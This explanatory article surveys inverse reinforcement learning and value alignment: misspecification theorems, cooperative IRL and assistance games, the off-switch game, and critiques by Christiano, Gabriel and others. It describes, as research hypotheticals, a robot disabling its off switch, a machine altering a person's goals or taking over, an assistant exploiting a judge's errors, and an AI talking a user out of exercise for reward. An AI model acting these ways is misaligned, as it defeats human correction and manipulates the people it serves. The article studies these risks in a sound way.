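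Which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, and nothing about the driver determines the right language. Even a small difference in length matters, because a typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit. If the two signs took ten extra bits, the prior would favour the rational driver by about 1,000 to 1. Control engineers already describe a good controller as minimising a loss, which is harmless as long as everyone remembers the sign. But a machine that treated the loss as what the driver wants, and maximised it, would choose routes with traffic jams.

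The result therefore rules out only inference that makes no assumptions about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann say the same, and call the assumptions that inference needs "normative assumptions". People must share some of these, since they often agree about what others want.

Evidence other than behaviour could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. The player may want the money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or the player may want to flatter the opponent by losing, and take the opponent's confidence as a sign of a better hand. The player calls either way but through a different calculation, so someone who could read the player's algorithm could identify the motive. For a human player, that would require knowing what the signals in the brain represent.

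### Which errors are harmless

In practice, researchers assume a model of the demonstrator's behaviour, so it matters how wrong that model can be. Skalse and Abate asked what an observer would infer from unlimited data if the demonstrator followed a different model from the assumed one. They judged the inferred reward by whether it had the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, whether it ranked all policies in the same order.

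| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Softmax over optimal values, as in Bayesian IRL | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong degree of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

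By the first standard, the softmax model works despite a lot of irrationality, as long as the demonstrator chooses the best action more often than any other. If someone takes the best road 60% of the time, it doesn't matter how they divide the other 40% among the worse roads. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because the action she takes most often at the donut shop's door is not the best one for her.

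A wrong degree of randomness is harmless because it only rescales the reward. In the commuter example, changing the assumed randomness shifted the most probable jam cost from 40 to 200. This is consistent with the theorem because both costs rank the two routes in the same order on ordinary mornings, and the theorem covers only the environment where the observer watched the driver.

By contrast, none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, by either standard. Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose its value somewhat arbitrarily. They presumed that a nearly correct value would still give a nearly correct ranking.

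### How much a small error can matter

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that a small error in the model's assumptions can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the error in the reward with a STARC distance scaled to run from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to an inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one. The same holds for errors in the dynamics.

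The explanation uses a world with three states, where an agent can go straight to the end or stop once on the way. The direct route gives a reward of 1. The true reward for the other route is 0 on the first step and 2 on the second. An alternative reward function gives 90 on the first step and −98 on the second.

| Reward | Direct route | With a stop, discount factor 0.90 | With a stop, discount factor 0.91 |
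|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Alternative | 1 | 1.80 | 0.82 |

The agent's real discount factor is 0.91, so it makes the stop. An observer who assumes 0.90 cannot tell the two rewards apart, since one is a shaped version of the other. If the observer picks the alternative reward, an agent that optimises it with the correct discount factor takes the direct route instead.

Wrong dynamics can even reverse the inferred preference. Suppose that on slippery ground a step to the right ends up straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If rewards for leftward moves are the negatives of these, the two functions are equivalent on slippery ground. On firm ground, where steps go straight, going right has the higher reward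 under the first function and going left under the second.

These are worst cases. The discount example needs rewards of 90 and −98 that almost cancel. An error one-tenth as large would need offsetting rewards about ten times as large. If every reward had to lie between −2 and 2, offsetting rewards in the same way could change the value of the stop by only about 0.02. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid the problem, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

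Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also began with a bad case. When actions are continuous, someone can always construct a demonstrator who is very close to the assumed model but leads the observer to badly wrong reward weights. The construction works by altering the demonstrator's choices at exactly the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Under further conditions, they proved that

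$$E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ contains the true weights and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. The right-hand side averages the divergence between the demonstrator's real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, so any improvement in the model of human behaviour tightens the bound.

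The main condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less inclined to choose it. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but many of the natural biases they tested satisfied it. They ran experiments in grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated biases and recordings of real people, and found that small errors in the model of the person did not produce large errors in the inferred reward.

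The two sets of theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward, while Skalse and Abate allow an algorithm to return any reward that fits. Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely determine a single reward, and that two rewards with similar numbers can still rank policies very differently. Hong and colleagues' more hopeful result is most relevant when a reward has a few well-chosen weights and the demonstrations vary enough to determine them. Neural rewards are closer to the case Skalse and Abate worry about.

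### Modelling the mistakes

If people's mistakes are systematic, a researcher can try to include them in the behavioural model. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan tested this in random MDPs and a driving simulation. Assuming softmax choice when the demonstrator had a different bias made reward inference much worse. But in many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough to improve inference greatly, even if the assumed strength was wrong. For a short-sighted driver, even a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness led to better inference than the softmax model.

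According to Hong and colleagues, this work also showed that a demonstrator with a known bias can reveal more than an optimal one. In the lunch example, a person who doesn't discount at all and walks straight to the café reveals only that the meal is worth more than a donut. But an observer who knows how Alice discounts can infer from her failed trip that the meal is worth between 1.5 and 3 donuts.

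Learning an unknown bias from data is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising early method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Starting near rationality is a normative assumption, since it rules out the anti-rational reading from the outset. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

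False beliefs may be easier to deal with, because researchers can sometimes estimate them separately. Someone steering a robot arm with unfamiliar controls might overshoot a cup, and the robot might infer that they wanted the plate behind it. Reddy and colleagues (2018) modelled the person's beliefs about how the device moves. According to Hong and colleagues, learning these beliefs explicitly made the inferred reward more accurate.

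Another approach is to study decisions that reveal more about a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make one yes-or-no decision at a time under uncertainty, and whose preferences consist of a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Suppose a doctor treats patients who have a 20% chance of a disease but not those who have a 15% chance. For this doctor, missing a case is between about 4 and 5.7 times as bad as treating someone needlessly. Decisions about patients with a 1% or 99% chance would have revealed far less. The paper proves that more uncertain decisions make preferences easier to identify, and that they can reveal the exact trade-off even if the person doesn't decide optimally. The result covers single decisions, so it doesn't directly apply to a sequence of decisions like Alice's walk.

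Kim and colleagues' 2026 method needs no behavioural model, only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. They argue that likelihood-based methods tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, which is the mistake Alice's observer makes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the limit is a normative assumption. It rules out the anti-rational driver, whose shortfall would be as large as possible, but not the driver with no preferences, whose shortfall is always zero.

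The method doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator if the demonstrators together cover enough of the task. But many human biases are common to almost everyone. If every demonstrator gives in to temptation at the same donut shop, adding more demonstrators provides little evidence that the café would have been better.

### From checked tasks to hard optimisation

A wrong model of the demonstrator's behaviour often does little harm when an engineer wants a machine to do one task and can check the result. If a robot loading a dish rack starts breaking plates, someone can stop it and correct the reward.

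A reward that passes such checks can still fail in a new situation. An app that infers a taste for donuts will correctly predict what Alice buys at the door, but if it books her lunch the night before, it will order donuts when she would have chosen the café. Hong and colleagues do not try to bound how badly an agent might perform in an unknown environment, because some environments greatly amplify small errors in the reward. A stronger optimiser makes such failures more likely, since it searches more widely for situations in which the inferred reward is high, including ones unlike any the demonstrator faced.

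Armstrong and Mindermann describe an extreme case in which the machine can change the person's goals. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to the person's present goals being the right measure of success, and a 1% probability to the new goals being the right measure if it changes them. Leaving the person alone is worth 10 either way. Changing their goals to something very easy is worth 5,000 by the new goals and 5 by the old ones. The expected value of interfering is 0.01 × 5,000 + 0.99 × 5, or about 55, which is more than 10, so the machine interferes. If the person is irrational, the machine has a reason to take over even when it is certain of their goals, because it could make them pursue those goals more effectively. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination, which is what most people would want to protect here.

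The numbers in this example are invented, and only a machine that can alter people would have this option. The example still shows why a small chance that the reward is wrong can dominate a powerful optimiser's decisions, even though it would barely affect a robot loading a dish rack. Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred rewards before using them, combining IRL with other sources of data, and using planning methods that account for possible errors in the reward.

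## How did it come to be proposed as a route to value alignment?

Ng and Russell proposed IRL as a way to build skilled agents and to study natural ones. Around 2014, Russell began to argue that AI researchers should make machines share human values, and suggested IRL as one way to do it. By 2016 he and his colleagues at Berkeley had decided that watching people and copying their reward was the wrong plan, and recast the problem as a game between a person and a machine.

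### From a suggestion to a research programme

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge, Russell (2014) called for a change in the goals of AI research. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute quoted his view that researchers should build intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence. He compared alignment to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers treat as part of their job. The quoted passage proposes no method for achieving alignment, but in an essay for Edge, Russell called a form of IRL "one possibility". He thought the research worthwhile even if superhuman machines were far off, because household robots and self-driving cars would also need to share many human values.

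Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, were just as cautious about IRL. Their article first appeared in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities. They argued that nobody can write down all the preferences a machine acting in many domains would need. Even a literal encoding of the law would work badly, because legislators rely on people to interpret laws sensibly. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a very capable agent might take control of its own reward signal. Machines may therefore have to learn values while they run, and IRL "may offer a viable approach". The article gives IRL one sentence, then mentions alternatives such as imitating how people acquire ethical values.

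In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In slides from January 2017, Russell (2017) summarised his approach in three ideas:

1. The robot's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible.
2. The robot starts out uncertain about what those values are.
3. Human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

IRL supplies the method for the third idea. In undated slides for another talk, Russell went further, claiming that IRL already had its "algorithms and theorems" in place. Such theorems exist, but Abbeel and Ng's guarantees good performance only in the environment where the demonstrator acted.

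Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) brought the argument to general readers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) considered the book important partly because it showed that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) says the book argues that "assistance games" could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. This is a much larger claim than Russell made in 2015, and it concerns a different method, in which inferring the reward is only one part.

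### Why the robot shouldn't want coffee

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explained why IRL alone is not enough. Suppose a robot watches someone drink coffee every morning and infers that drinking coffee has a high reward. If the robot adopts this reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing it to the person. An easy fix is to give the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the person's reward, and have it treat whatever it infers as information about that objective.

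A harder problem is that IRL assumes the person is just doing the task well, not trying to teach it. Making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach the robot. A good teacher might explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and let it make a bad cup. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL doesn't model any of these interactions, because it assumes that the robot only watches and that the person ignores it.

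### One reward, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore defined cooperative IRL, now usually called an assistance game. The reward function $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. At the start, chance draws $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, so the best pair of policies maximises

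$$E\left[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

The human teaches and the robot learns because both get more reward when the robot is better informed. Neither player gets extra reward for the teaching or learning itself.

Planning for two players with private information can take doubly exponential computation. In this game, the only private information is $\theta$, which let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a partially observable MDP with a single decision-maker. This decision-maker is a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule for what to do under each possible $\theta$. The human's action then reveals something about $\theta$, which the coordinator uses to update its belief. The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state and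 its belief about $\theta$, without remembering the whole history.

With five human actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, the coordinator still has $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, rules to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this complexity by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Its method also allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational.

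### Teaching by giving something up

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if alone is generally not the human's best strategy, even when the robot expects the human to act that way. In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

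Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human acting as if alone makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each item, the pair is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that the human values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

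Making one of each always leads to a total of 51, while making two staples leads to $92(1-\theta)$. The human should therefore make one of each when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A human acting alone would have a reason to do so only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

A larger test used a robot moving around a grid. For the first half of the time, a simulated human steered it, and the robot inferred a reward by maximum entropy IRL. The robot then started from a random position and acted on its own. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and the researchers tried 500 random sets of weights. An "expert" human simply collected as much reward as possible. An "instructive" one chose the path $\tau$ that maximised

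$$\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)-\eta\,\|\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\|^2$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is the path's feature totals, $\phi_\theta$ is the totals the robot would expect from someone with weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much reward to sacrifice for clarity. In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive human visited both good areas.

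Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot later lost, the error in the inferred reward, and the difference in predicted behaviour. The robot lost least when it expected a moderately noisy human. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour, and when it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many rewards that predicted the same path.

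The experiment used simulated humans, so it shows that teaching would help, but not that people teach this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to adapt their demonstrations. If they are right, an IRL system that assumes ordinary expert behaviour will incorrectly model the users who try hardest to help it.

### When a robot should let itself be switched off

The game also supports an argument about control. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. The robot has a plan worth $U$ to the human, but it doesn't know $U$. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether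 to switch it off.

Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −20. If the plan has an 80% chance of being good, acting at once is worth 4 on average. A human who never errs would stop only bad plans, so waiting is worth 8. But if the human makes the wrong decision too often, waiting loses its advantage:

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
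|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets a plan of value $U$ go ahead, and its slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly the decision responds to that value. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when it is uncertain enough and the human's decisions match the human's interests well enough.

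Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. A robot made as uncertain as possible would be bad at choosing which plans to propose. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more plans to choose from.

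The result depends on the robot getting information only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. The table also shows that the robot defers less as it learns. They partly answer this worry by noting that even a robot that knows a person's preferences exactly may lack facts the person has, which gives it a reason to leave the switch working.

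Later researchers relaxed the model of the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original normal and softmax assumptions typically unrealistic, and characterises the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) considered several kinds of limited rationality and found that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility, though the table shows that this uncertainty isn't always enough.

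### Counting surprises

Cooperative IRL doesn't remove the ambiguity of rewards. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that cooperative IRL considers a single environment, where many rewards can still explain what the human does. They instead study an agent that serves the same person through a series of tasks.

Each task has a known reward, such as points for parallel parking. The person also has an unknown reward $\theta_\star$ that stays the same across tasks and covers things like courtesy, health and obeying the law. A car that parks neatly but boxes in its neighbours scores well on the task reward alone. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If that policy falls short of the person's best policy by more than $\epsilon$, the person is surprised and demonstrates what they wanted.

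The agent's algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every reward still considered possible.
2. Plan each task as if the reward at the centre were the true one.
3. After a surprise, discard the half of the ellipsoid in which the agent's policy would have beaten the demonstration.
4. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, and continue.

Each surprise shrinks the ellipsoid by at least a fixed proportion, but the algorithm never discards rewards very close to the true one, so the surprises must eventually stop. If $\theta_\star$ has $d$ components between −1 and 1, and the values of policies are suitably scaled, the number of surprises is at most

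$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

however many tasks there are, and even if an adversary chooses them. With three features and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 100. With a separate reward for each of 1,000 states, it is about 14 million, so the guarantee is useful only if a few features capture what the person cares about. Amin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid a number of surprises proportional to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ in the worst case.

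An agent that can design its own tasks learns much faster. It can offer a known reward for staying in a state, see whether the person stays or leaves, and each time halve the range of possible values for that state's reward. One task can do this for every state at once, so seven demonstrations are enough to determine every state's reward, relative to a reference state, to within 0.01.

These theorems require a person who notices every serious mistake and then demonstrates the best policy. They also limit how many surprises occur, but not how bad each one is. That matters little if the person reviews each plan before the agent acts, but without that review, a single surprise could do great harm.

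### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in Minecraft, a block-building video game. Only the human sees the plan of the house. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

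An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Before it can infer the goal, the assistant places most blocks incorrectly, so early training mainly teaches it to stop building. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One neural network predicts the intended house, the human's next action, the value of the situation and a good action for the assistant. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to look ahead.

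The assistant also needed a simulated human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models with them. A nearly softmax-rational model completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. Behavioural cloning predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, completing 71% in 20 minutes, while people completed 95%. Training with a model that combined cloning with planning produced the best assistants, and training with models that assumed rationality produced the worst. This is practical evidence against the softmax assumption that much of IRL relies on.

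They compared AssistanceZero with an assistant fine-tuned to imitate a human expert, first with the simulated human and then with 16 people:

| Assistant | Simulated human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant | Helpfulness rated by people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none | not rated |
| Fine-tuned by imitation | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
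| Human expert | not tested | not tested | 4.0 |

With AssistanceZero, participants needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

The comparison with imitation is less impressive because the expert's help came from only nine recorded sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test full RLHF, because annotators find it hard to judge a single move left or up. Most importantly, they drew the training goals from a dataset of houses, and nobody has a comparable dataset of human values. The assistant had already learned what houses look like when it had to work out which one a person wanted.

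Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models. One model would play a user with a task, the assistant would try to help over a whole conversation, and another model would judge whether the task was complete. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would check its work against the real task. The judge's assessments would still only approximate what people want, so the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

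Research on the theory continued in 2026. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a game played over many rounds, in which the human's preference in each round is private and the assistant responds to the human's action. It introduces assistance regret, a measure of how far the pair falls short. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* examines turn-taking games and stresses that what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole policy. In the office-supplies game, for example, when the human chooses one of each item, the robot can infer that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 if the human is ignoring it, but only that $\theta$ is between 0.45 and 0.55 if the human is teaching.

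### Objections to the game

That dependence is a practical problem because the best pair of policies assumes that both players have agreed on how to play, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it is "clearly infeasible" to program the human. They present the solution as a guide for designing algorithms and perhaps for training people to teach, and leave to later work how two independent players would reach such an agreement. The players must also share a lot of knowledge. In the version of the game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot starts out knowing the distribution of possible human utilities and how noisy the human's choices are. A real designer would have to estimate both, and a wrong estimate would bring back the errors that misspecification causes in ordinary IRL.

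*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. The robot is uncertain about which utility function the human has, but it always assumes the human has one. If people's values don't form a utility function, more observation will make the robot more confident in a wrong description. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues openly assume that the human acts, at least approximately, according to a utility function. Benavoli and colleagues have begun to relax this assumption by extending their analysis to people who cannot compare some of their options. This makes the model more realistic, but someone must still specify what form a person's preferences can take.

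*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) accepts the case for uncertainty about a person's preferences and argues that an assistant should also be unsure about the person's condition and how they understand the situation. For example, someone who is exhausted may approve a plan they would normally reject. An assistant that is uncertain only about their preferences would take the approval as evidence that they like the plan. The paper also argues that the assistant should keep open the channels through which the person can correct it.

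The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that machines are ready to learn ethics from behaviour. According to a summary by the Santa Fe Institute, where she is a professor, she argues that ideas such as kindness depend heavily on context, and that machines must first grasp humanlike concepts. Russell and colleagues' research priorities had included the related problem of how a machine's learned versions of human concepts would hold up in radically new situations. The assistance game doesn't solve this problem, because a robot can infer how much a person values kindness only if $\theta$ can already represent kindness.

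## How do its aims differ from those of value alignment?

Most IRL research is aimed at tasks like route planning, where a system learns how people drive so that it can suggest routes they will want to take. Value alignment also has to cover tasks like arranging a commuter's day, where an AI assistant must decide whether the commuter should drive at all.

| | IRL: the route planner | Value alignment: the assistant |
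|---|---|---|
| What it infers | A reward that fits the recorded routes | What people value, including things no route reveals |
| Whose it is | One driver's, or a group's treated as one driver's | Everyone's whom the decision affects, even if they disagree |
| Where it must hold | The recorded roads and conditions, or similar ones | Any situation the assistant may face, including ones nobody has demonstrated |
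| What counts as success | The routes match, or an agent trained on the reward drives well | The assistant acts as it should, even where people's own choices were mistaken |
| What an error costs | Usually a slower trip, which the driver can refuse | Possibly harm that nobody notices in time to reverse |
| Kind of question | Descriptive: what explains this behaviour? | Partly normative: what should the assistant do? |

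The middle column describes the usual engineering use of IRL. Economists and neuroscientists need more from the reward, but they still aim to describe what drivers or mice want and don't have to decide whether they should want it.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished a narrow and an ambitious version of the goal of building a system that learns what people want. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* explains that in the narrow version, the system learns a person's immediate aims, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It corrects only what the person would recognise as an error. In the ambitious version, the system learns the person's very long-term preferences well enough to go on pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow.

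Rohin Shah developed the distinction in *Value Learning*, a series of posts from 2018 and 2019. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, he defined the ambitious kind as learning an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI optimising it could improve the world more than people could themselves. He defined narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in some domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to new circumstances. This definition is broader than Christiano's because it includes pure imitation, which doesn't require the system to represent any preferences. Narrowness is also a matter of degree, so a program that learns what someone likes to eat is much narrower than one that helps them achieve their life goals.

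Shah claimed that nearly all research on learning preferences, including most IRL, is of the narrow kind. Early algorithms tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals, and adversarial IRL aimed for only modest generalisation. The claim still fits most of the later work. Google's planner recommends routes on roads that people already use, and even the assistance game in Minecraft covers only building houses. However, Shah's two categories leave out the scientific uses of IRL, which don't aim to produce helpful behaviour.

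Shah regarded even ambitious value learning as a solution to only part of the problem. It would define the behaviour we want from an AI but wouldn't get a real system to produce it. To study the definition separately, he assumed unlimited computing power and data, which could include how a person given false memories of how they got there would react in any simulated situation. This let him set aside practical problems, such as a system acting on its estimate of the utility function before the estimate is good enough.

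One commenter objected that a person with different memories might have different values. For example, a commuter who had grown up in a city full of cyclists might not want a car, and it isn't clear which version of this person the assistant should serve. Shah replied that this objection, if correct, is a reason to doubt every plan in which an AI optimises a utility function, however the AI obtained it.

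### Why unlimited data would not be enough

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano gave the observer every possible advantage. The observer has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought that this problem was still wide open, for the following reasons:

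1. A more accurate model of a person gets closer to copying them. A perfect one would suggest exactly the routes the commuter would have taken anyway.
2. To do better than the person, a system has to depart from some of their behaviour and keep the rest.
3. It therefore needs a model of the person's mistakes, which determines what to discard.
4. The usual test of a model, whether it predicts well, cannot show which behaviour is a mistake.

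Suppose the commuter drives two kilometres to work every day. In one model, they value the ten minutes that driving saves, while in another they value exercise more but give in to convenience each morning. Both models predict the same drive, but an assistant using the first would warm up the car, and one using the second would suggest cycling. The complete table also includes what the commuter would answer if asked, perhaps "I really should cycle", but someone still has to decide whether the answer or the driving is the mistake.

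Armstrong and Mindermann later made a similar point formally, showing that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward from their rationality. Christiano also doubted that a correct answer exists in every case, since the most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values. He thought a model of how people fall short of their goals would be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

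He thought IRL could still work in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is good enough. His example was driving from A to B, which he contrasted with designing a city or running a company. The route planner also has an easier task than the assistant because the driver chooses the destination, while the assistant has to consider whether the person should make the trip at all.

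### From what people choose to what they should get

Even a perfect model of mistakes would not settle what the assistant should do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things that an AI could follow, and they can lead to different decisions about the same commute:

| The assistant follows | What it might do | What IRL can contribute |
|---|---|---|
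| Instructions | Told to get the commuter to work as fast as possible, it ignores speed limits | Little |
| Expressed intentions | It finds the fastest safe and legal way | Background knowledge about what people usually mean |
| Revealed preferences | It gets the car ready, because the commuter always drives | The preferences themselves, as far as the data identify them |
| Informed preferences | It suggests a new train that the commuter doesn't know about | An estimate, given a model of the commuter's beliefs and mistakes |
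| Interests | It suggests cycling, for the sake of the commuter's health | Little without separate evidence about well-being |
| Values | It won't help an exhausted commuter drive, because of the danger to others | Evidence about what people do, but not about what is right |

IRL is closest to the third option, which Gabriel considers insufficient for three reasons. People choose things that harm them, for instance through addiction or ignorance. They have preferences, some malicious, about how others should live. They also adapt their preferences to what they can get, so a commuter who has never had a reliable bus may have stopped wanting one. An assistant that relied on this person's choices would treat the poor service as what the commuter prefers.

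Moving down the table solves only some of these problems. A rational and fully informed person can still want to hurt somebody. An action can also be in a person's interest even though they have no right to do it, as when a driver saves time by speeding past a school. Gabriel therefore favours alignment with moral principles, which can combine a person's directions with limits on what the AI may do for them.

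He argues more generally that facts about what people do cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. Learning from examples doesn't avoid moral judgement, because someone has to choose the examples. An engineer who removes drunk drivers' trips from the planner's training data has already made such a judgement, although an easy one. The argument is a strong objection to the idea that enough data would make an AI ethical, but a weaker one to Russell's proposal, which treats human behaviour as the best source of information about human values.

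### Values that don't fit in a reward

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, even when an AI infers them correctly. The paper accepts that learning a reward can be appropriate in narrow settings such as travel planning, where people are usually willing to trade time against comfort, so a single number can represent how good a route is. Its objections apply to assistants with a much wider role.

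A reward function always ranks one option above another or makes them exactly equal. Suppose someone could take a better job in another city but would have to leave their elderly parents. They may consider neither option better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make them prefer the job, but it may not. A single reward function cannot represent this pattern of preferences. A reward that depends only on the present state also cannot represent the importance of keeping a promise, unless the state includes a record of the promise.

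Their second objection is that people construct preferences from reasons. One commuter may prefer the car to the bus because it is faster, another because they feel unsafe at the bus stop. They make the same choice, but a faster bus would appeal only to the first. IRL can represent some reasons as features, but this is harder for a concept such as helpfulness, because judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what someone else is trying to do.

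Preferences also change, and an assistant can influence how. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an AI that has a separate reward for each context, such as each kind of request, and maximises the total. If it gets more reward when the commuter asks for a lift than when they ask for help getting fit, it has an incentive to talk them out of exercising.

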